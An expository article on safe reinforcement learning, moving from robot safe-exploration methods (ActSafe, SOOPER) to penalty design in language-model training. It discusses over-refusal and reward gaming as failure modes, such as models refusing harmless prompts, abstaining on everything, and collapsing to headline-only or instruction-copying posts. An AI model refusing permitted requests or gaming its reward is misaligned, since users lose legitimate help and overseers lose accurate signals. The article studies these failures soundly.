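Under assumptions about how smoothly the system behaves, As and colleagues prove that the agent stays within the limit in every episode, with high probability. They also prove that it ends with nearly the best policy it can reach by gradually widening the safe set. Their bound on the number of exploratory episodes grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

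In two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the agent had no violations while it explored, but it ended with less reward than versions that did not plan for the worst case. In tasks with camera images, the researchers did not count violations during the first 200,000 steps. These steps made up less than 5% of the training data, but an untrained robot is likely to fall most often during them. After that, *ActSafe* had far fewer violations than the comparison methods, with slightly less reward than the strongest of them. When the tasks gave no reward for partial progress, it did much better than a version that pursued only reward.

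### SOOPER: explore until the prior policy is needed

Several of the same researchers have since combined the two phases in SOOPER, which pursues reward and reduces uncertainty at the same time (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*). SOOPER starts with a *prior policy* that is safe but may be poor at the task, such as the beam robot's slow gait. The prior policy can come from recorded data or a simulator. A second policy learns to do better, and the prior policy takes over when the second becomes too risky.

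SOOPER decides when to switch with a pessimistic estimate, $Q_c$. This is the expected future cost if the robot takes the proposed action now and follows the prior policy afterwards, plus an allowance for the model's uncertainty at every step:

$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\big(c_k + \lambda_{\text{pess}}\,\sigma_k\big)\right]$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the uncertainty at step $k$ and $\lambda_{\text{pess}}$ is the degree of pessimism. At time $t$, the robot may take the new policy's action only if

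$$\text{cost so far} + \gamma^t Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

The prior policy acts when the estimated risk is too high. This estimate is the predicted probability of failure plus $\lambda_{\text{pess}}$ times the model's total uncertainty. Suppose the prior policy is a slow gait, and the model predicts a 0.1% chance of a fall if the robot takes one quick step and then returns to that gait, with a total uncertainty of 0.02. If $\lambda_{\text{pess}}$ is 0.1, the estimate is 0.003 and the robot may take the step. If $\lambda_{\text{pess}}$ is 1, the estimate is 0.021 and the robot keeps to the slow gait. It then learns nothing about the quick step, so a larger $\lambda_{\text{pess}}$ reduces exploration.

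The new policy trains in episodes simulated by the model. A simulated episode ends whenever the prior policy would have to take over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the return the prior policy would earn from there. This estimate replaces the large penalty that causes stalling. If the robot earns 10 with the quick gait, 8 with the slow one and 8 after an interruption, trying the quick gait can't lower its return. If the estimate after an interruption is only 6, the quick gait has to succeed more than half the time to be worth choosing, compared with 91% of the time under a penalty of 100.

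At every step, SOOPER adds a bonus proportional to $\sigma$, which rewards the robot for going where the model is uncertain. The switching rule still restricts what the robot may try in reality. As uncertainty shrinks, $Q_c$ drops and the robot can use the quick gait more often.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Wendl and colleagues prove that expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, with high probability, and that the average shortfall in return shrinks towards zero. Their bound on the total shortfall over $N$ episodes is $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the system. The bound on the average therefore shrinks towards zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than the seventh root of $N$.

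The proofs assume that random disturbances follow a normal distribution, that small changes in state or action have small effects, and that the model's margins of error contain the true values. The prior policy must also stay within the limit in every version of the environment that seems possible at the start. The assumption about small changes fails on the beam if a fraction of a degree separates a recovery from a fall. It also fails in the navigation experiments, where cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard. The experiments estimate uncertainty with a group of neural networks, whose margins of error are not guaranteed to be right.

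Even with a perfect model, the switching rule can let the robot exceed the risk limit when falls happen by chance. Suppose the slow gait never causes a fall and each quick step has a 0.5% risk of one. Before each quick step, the cost so far is zero and the predicted cost is 0.005, so the rule allows the step. Ten quick steps carry a 4.9% chance of a fall, nearly five times the limit. This happens because the rule counts costs that have already occurred, but not risks that the robot took without falling. Subtracting each quick step's added risk from the limit would fix this, and the robot could then take only two per crossing. The problem matters less when cost builds up in many small units, because every unit reduces what the robot may still incur.

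### What SOOPER achieved in simulation and on a real car

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER in five simulated tasks, including walking robots, navigation and a race car. They trained each prior policy in a simulator with somewhat wrong physics, then continued training with the correct physics. For example, the race car's first simulator ignored the forces between tyres and ground. The comparison methods started from the same prior policies. Averaged over 128 episodes, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training in all five tasks, though single episodes may have exceeded it. Its final return matched or beat that of every other method that stayed within the limit.

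SOOPER also worked with camera images and with a prior policy trained offline on two million recorded steps. In the most important test, a real remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. It started with a prior policy trained in a simulator. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled that policy's reward while keeping average cost within the limit. In another test, the researchers drove the car with the simulator-trained policy for about ten minutes and trained a new prior policy offline on the recordings. SOOPER improved on this policy too, again without exceeding the limit. These results are stronger evidence than simulation alone, but they come from one small car and one obstacle course.

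Another experiment showed that a fallback can keep a new policy safe without teaching it the task. The researchers halved the size of the goal in a navigation task, which made it harder to find. A new policy that started from scratch did not learn the task within 200 episodes, even with the old policy as a safe fallback. A new policy that started as a copy of the old one did learn the task. A simple braking manoeuvre as the fallback also kept the robot within the limit, but learning was slower.

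In a pole-balancing task, raising $\lambda_{\text{pess}}$ kept cost within the limit more reliably but reduced performance. Wendl and colleagues call this an inherent trade-off between pessimism and exploration. The drop in performance was small compared with CAP's failure at a $\kappa$ of 10, possibly because an overcautious SOOPER agent still gets the same reward as its prior policy. An exploration bonus that was too small left the safe region unexplored, and one that was too large drew the agent away from the task.

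### Data without accidents

Even 10,000 recorded crossings may not contain a fall. A cloned policy then has no example of how to recover from a severe lean. A group of learned models may be no better, because they may all predict that the robot will stay upright. CAP and SOOPER infer uncertainty largely from the models' outputs, so they may miss an error that all the models share.

Marking unsafe states by hand, as in SMBPO, reduces the need for data on falls. The model then has to predict how far the robot will lean, and the engineer decides what angle is unsafe. Controlled falls can also supply the missing data, as they do for the safety critic in *Recovery RL*. A new offline policy still needs a cautious first trial because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, measuring its true value usually requires running it.

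### When the simulator is wrong

The safety of a prior policy trained in a simulator depends on how realistic the simulator is. Wendl and colleagues trained theirs on many versions of the physics, for example with different pole lengths or motor strengths, and added cost wherever the versions' predictions differed. This makes the policy more cautious where the simulator is least reliable. The added cost does not help if the real beam is more slippery than every simulated one. In that case, the slow gait may be unsafe too, which would leave SOOPER without a safe fallback.

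The prior policies tolerated some disturbance that was absent from their training. SOOPER stayed within the limit when the researchers added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1. In a navigation task, it also reached the same final performance from three prior policies that differed in caution. An engineer who doubts the simulator can therefore choose a more cautious prior policy, though learning will probably be slower. It also helps to test the prior policy alone before the new one begins to explore. If the limit is one fall per hundred crossings, the test takes about 300 crossings without a fall.

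### Losing the prior's safety during fine-tuning

A safe starting policy can become unsafe as soon as training changes it. Yang and colleagues pretrained two constrained algorithms to explore safely and then gave them the real task. Pretraining did not make them safer and sometimes made things worse. The researchers suggest that the agents struggled to adapt to the new reward, especially the agent whose critic had already learned to predict the old reward.

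A few bad updates could make the robot on the beam stall, which pretraining was meant to prevent. With a penalty of 100, a drop in its success rate from 99.5% to 85% lowers its average return per attempt from 9.45 to −6.5, so it does better by standing still. An engineer could reduce this risk by running the policy unchanged until the critic predicts its returns well, and only then allowing updates.

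Having a fallback during training does not guarantee that the new policy will be safe without it. EGPO stayed within the limit while its expert could intervene, but the policy it trained was unsafe on its own. The student in guided safe exploration became safe on its own, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the extra reward for acting like the guide. SOOPER keeps an unchanged copy of the prior policy, and its agents needed that copy less often as training went on. When the researchers stopped ending simulated episodes early, the new policy received no signal that it had triggered the prior policy, and its costs remained high.

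*Failure-Aware RL* (2026), a method for robots that handle objects, also keeps a safeguard during fine-tuning. It trains a policy offline and then improves it on the live task with PPO, while a recovery policy replaces risky actions, as in *Recovery RL*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* states that offline training is "not a loophole around safety". Once the policy starts to collect new data, it has to meet the same safety requirements as any other policy that learns on a live system.

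## Penalties in the training of language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, the programs behind chatbots. An episode is usually one answer to one prompt, and the penalty is for a harmful or false answer. The model can always avoid the penalty by refusing to help or saying that it doesn't know. If such a reply scores 0, it is equivalent to the beam robot standing still, and a model that fails often enough may learn to respond that way to every prompt.

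Unlike standing still, refusing is sometimes right. A model should refuse a request for help with blackmail, and "I don't know" is better than an invented fact. Refusing or abstaining is a failure only when the model could have given a safe and correct answer. Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests *over-refusal* and test for it with prompts that only look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

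### Eight answers to one prompt

Many recent models train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores each one and compares it with the group's average. The *advantage* of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its score. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a group of eight contains one good answer, one refusal and six harmful answers:

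| Answer | Advantage if harm scores −1 | Advantage if harm scores −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer (+1) | 2.33 | 1.74 |
| Refusal (0) | 0.90 | 1.72 |
| Each harmful answer | −0.54 | −0.58 |

The larger penalty barely strengthens the training signal against harmful answers, but it almost removes the signal to help rather than refuse. The good answer still scores one point more than the refusal, but the standard deviation has risen from 0.7 to 43.5, so the normalized difference falls from 1.44 to 0.02.

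Once a group contains no harmful answers, training again favors good answers over refusals. In a group of four good answers and four refusals, the good answers have an advantage of +1 and the refusals −1, whatever the penalty for harm. By then, however, the model may refuse so often that most groups contain only refusals.

At that stage, the size of the penalty hardly matters. In a group with seven refusals, a single good answer has an advantage of 2.65 and a single harmful answer has an advantage of −2.65, whether harm scores −1 or −100. The break-even success rate is therefore about 50% for any penalty, as long as groups rarely contain two attempts. A model that would answer well 60% of the time can slowly recover, while one at 30% keeps refusing. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, so a larger penalty still has a larger effect.

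### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight answers are equally bad, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. A larger penalty does not help, because it lowers the average by the same amount as each score. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained models on harmful prompts with a simple safe-or-unsafe reward and found that half of the groups of eight were entirely unsafe. If each answer is safe with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ answers contains both kinds is

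$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight answers, this is 99% when $p$ is 0.5, 34% when it is 0.05 and 8% when it is 0.01, so the model learns least from the prompts where it most needs to improve.

Other parts of the training objective still apply when the advantages are zero. One keeps the model close to its starting point, and another, the entropy bonus, rewards varied answers. On difficult prompts, the model kept giving unsafe answers, and the answers became more varied, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the entropy bonus.

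Their method, Beacon, also trains the model to imitate a safe reference answer to each harmful prompt, so the model still has something to learn from when every answer in a group is unsafe. For harmless prompts, it adds a reward for usefulness and keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The table shows the average share of harmful answers on three tests and the share of harmless prompts that the model refused.

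| Model | Harmful: before | Harmful: GRPO | Harmful: Beacon | Refused: before | Refused: GRPO | Refused: Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8% | 33.0% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% | 20.0% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.9% | 30.8% | 21.5% | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.0% | 13.0% | 8.2% | 0.4% | 25.6% | 0.4% |

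With GRPO alone, the model whose harmful answers fell most also became by far the most likely to refuse harmless prompts. Beacon avoided this, but the reference answers may account for much of its success on the Qwen models. ThinkSafe, which only imitates those answers, reduced harmful answers on Qwen3-8B to 5.6%.

Chen and colleagues also summarise safety by averaging the three harm rates with the refusal rate, where lower is better. A model that refused everything would score 25%, which is better than either DeepSeek model scored before training, so the harm rates and the refusal rate need to be read separately.

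### Making refusal cost something

Over-refusal is likely when the reward measures only safety. In *InvThink* (2025), the reward is 1 minus an automatic risk score. If a helpful answer to a harmless prompt has a risk score of 0.05, it earns 0.95, while a refusal with no risk earns 1. Refusing every prompt then maximizes the reward. A variant in the same paper subtracts 0.3 when the model refuses a prompt that a safety judge considers safe, so the refusal earns 0.7, less than the helpful answer's 0.95.

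The parts of Beacon that protect harmless prompts had a similar effect. On Qwen3-8B, training with only the parts that strengthen the safety signal gave an over-refusal rate of 14.4%. Adding the usefulness reward and the pull towards the original behaviour on harmless prompts reduced the rate to 1.2%.

Caution can spread from harmful to harmless prompts because the same network processes both. Similarly, the beam robot with a shared network may give up the wide beam because of falls from the narrow one. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that harmful prompts and harmless prompts that are wrongly refused are separable in some intermediate layers but become increasingly entangled in deeper ones.

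Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, mix harmless prompts into training to prevent a collapse into strict refusals. To let the model explore, they also reward unsafe ideas, up to a cap, in the reasoning it writes before answering, but they require the final answer to be safe. This is meant to make the model examine what a suspicious prompt might mean before it decides whether to refuse.

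An early version gave the whole response a single combined reward. The reasoning became increasingly harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. Separate rewards for the reasoning and the answer made training stable. Kim and Kumar report that their 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance between safety and refusal among open models of its class and size. The method is less suitable if users can read the reasoning, since they would see the harmful content.

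### A separate model for harm

Another approach is to keep harm out of the reward and limit it separately. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the multiplier method to language models. Crowdworkers compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so a refusal could rank high for harmlessness and low for helpfulness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements, and a multiplier adjusted the weight on cost during training.

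After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model as more helpful than the original, so it had not just learned to refuse. But much of the evaluation used prompts related to safety, so it is a weak test of whether the model refuses ordinary requests too often.

The researchers also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but did worse than the multiplier.

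The cost model can still encourage refusal because its scores go below zero for safe answers. If a helpful, harmless answer has a cost of −2 and a refusal has a cost of −6, a multiplier of 1 gives the refusal a four-point advantage, although neither does any harm. Very safe refusals can also offset harmful answers, since the limit applies to the average cost. Setting all negative costs to zero would remove both effects, but Dai and colleagues did not test this.

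Later work has kept the two models but combined them differently. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also process images, and divides the combined objective by 1 plus the multiplier, as Stooke and colleagues did for robots. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps the multiplier in a test on a very small model (70 million parameters). *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

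Other successors change the limit or the training method. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost only when the model writes its answer.

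### A score for "I don't know"

Researchers can study abstention on factual questions with a three-valued reward. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, the same scoring Che and colleagues analysed. They trained a small model on logic puzzles, two thirds of them easy, with a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

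| Penalty λ | Break-even success rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | About 15% of answers wrong, almost no abstention |
| 1, 2 or 5 | 50–83% | Under 2% wrong. The model abstains on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones |
| 10 | 91% | Under 1% wrong. Abstention on easy puzzles reaches 97%, then falls to 10% |
| 20 | 95% | The model abstains on everything |

The run with a penalty of 10 nearly stalled around step 80 but recovered by step 300. Its ratio of penalty to reward is the same as for a beam robot that earns 10 for a crossing and loses 100 for a fall. The model probably recovered because it still attempted a few easy puzzles and solved more than 91% of them, so attempts became more frequent again. With a penalty of 20, it would have needed to solve more than 95%.

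For a larger model that started from a short period of ordinary training, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers on harder mathematics problems from 11.4% to 2.75%. But the model also abstained on 34% of the problems, and its correct answers fell from about 89% to 63%. It lost about three correct answers for each wrong one it avoided, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than about three times as bad as a correct one is good. A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers to 6.25%, and the model still solved 87.6% of the problems.

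Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, fixed the score for a false answer at −1 and varied the score for abstaining. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO to answer factual questions using retrieved documents.

| Score for abstaining | Break-even success rate | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
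| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the score from −1 to 0 halved the false answers and reduced correct ones by less than four percentage points. Raising it further to +0.5 reduced correct answers by another six points and false ones by less than four.

A bad scoring program can cause a stall even with such a mild penalty. When a simple rule-based program replaced the language model that checked the answers, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. The rules probably rejected correct answers with unexpected wording. If a model answers half of the questions correctly and the program accepts only half of those answers, its measured success rate is 25%, below the break-even rate of 50%.

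Wei and colleagues also tried giving a reward of 1 for abstaining on any question that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts. This did not improve on the plain three-valued reward, probably because the model learned to answer some of those questions during training.

With their scores, abstaining has a negative advantage only if correct answers outnumber false ones. Their claim that training discourages abstention whenever a group contains a correct answer is therefore too general. In the earlier group of eight, the refusal had an advantage of 0.90 even though the group contained a correct answer.

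### Stacked penalties and harder prompts

Several small penalties can add up to a large one. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to write social media posts about news articles. The model received more reward for posts that resembled popular ones and lost reward for copying the prompt, repeating itself or writing nothing. After about 100 steps of their first long run, all eight answers in a group were identical, each just a headline and a link. Later, under several penalties at once, the model began to copy its instructions.

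They conclude that the penalties overwhelmed the rewards, which were typically between 0.1 and 0.8. That is plausible, but it rests on one report of a project without a controlled comparison, and the report's figures are inconsistent. It gives 0.85 both as the total penalty that caused the failure and as the total after they reduced it from 2.8. Even the reduced total exceeds their own limit for penalties, which is half of a typical reward.

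Krishnan and Evans also suggest that the model made its answers identical because this produced no updates, which the optimiser treated as safe. A simpler explanation is that the model converged on a reply that avoided penalties, and identical scores then produced no updates to change it.

To get it out of this state, they used a short curriculum that favoured prompts where the best answer scored well above the average, with 5% easy prompts mixed in to prevent forgetting. In their example, a post became more specific after 15 steps. One example is weak evidence, but the formula for mixed groups supports choosing prompts by difficulty. If practice on easier prompts raises the chance of a safe answer to a hard one from 1% to 5%, the share of groups that provide a training signal for the hard prompt rises from 8% to 34%.

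### How language models differ from robots

A language model starts this training with considerable skill because it has already learned from a vast amount of text. Llama answered 49% of the questions correctly before the *TruthRL* training. An untrained beam robot has no comparable skill, so it needs easier tasks or demonstrations to produce its first success. A language model is more likely to need protection for the skills it already has, and Beacon pulls the model towards its original behaviour to protect those skills. On the hardest prompts, though, a language model can start with as little skill as the robot.

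If only a scoring program processes a bad answer in a closed training run, the answer wastes a little computing time but harms no one, as with a fall in a simulator. Developers can therefore start with a small penalty without putting anyone at risk.

Bad samples can do harm during training when people have to read them. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers label harmful text, and organised regular meetings to reduce their stress. Bad samples can also do harm when the model can act during training. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses GRPO to train models that call software tools over several steps, with a reward that covers both safe tool use and refusal. If the tools are real, a bad sample can delete a file or send a message, so developers need to simulate the tools or block dangerous actions, much as the beam robot needs a harness.
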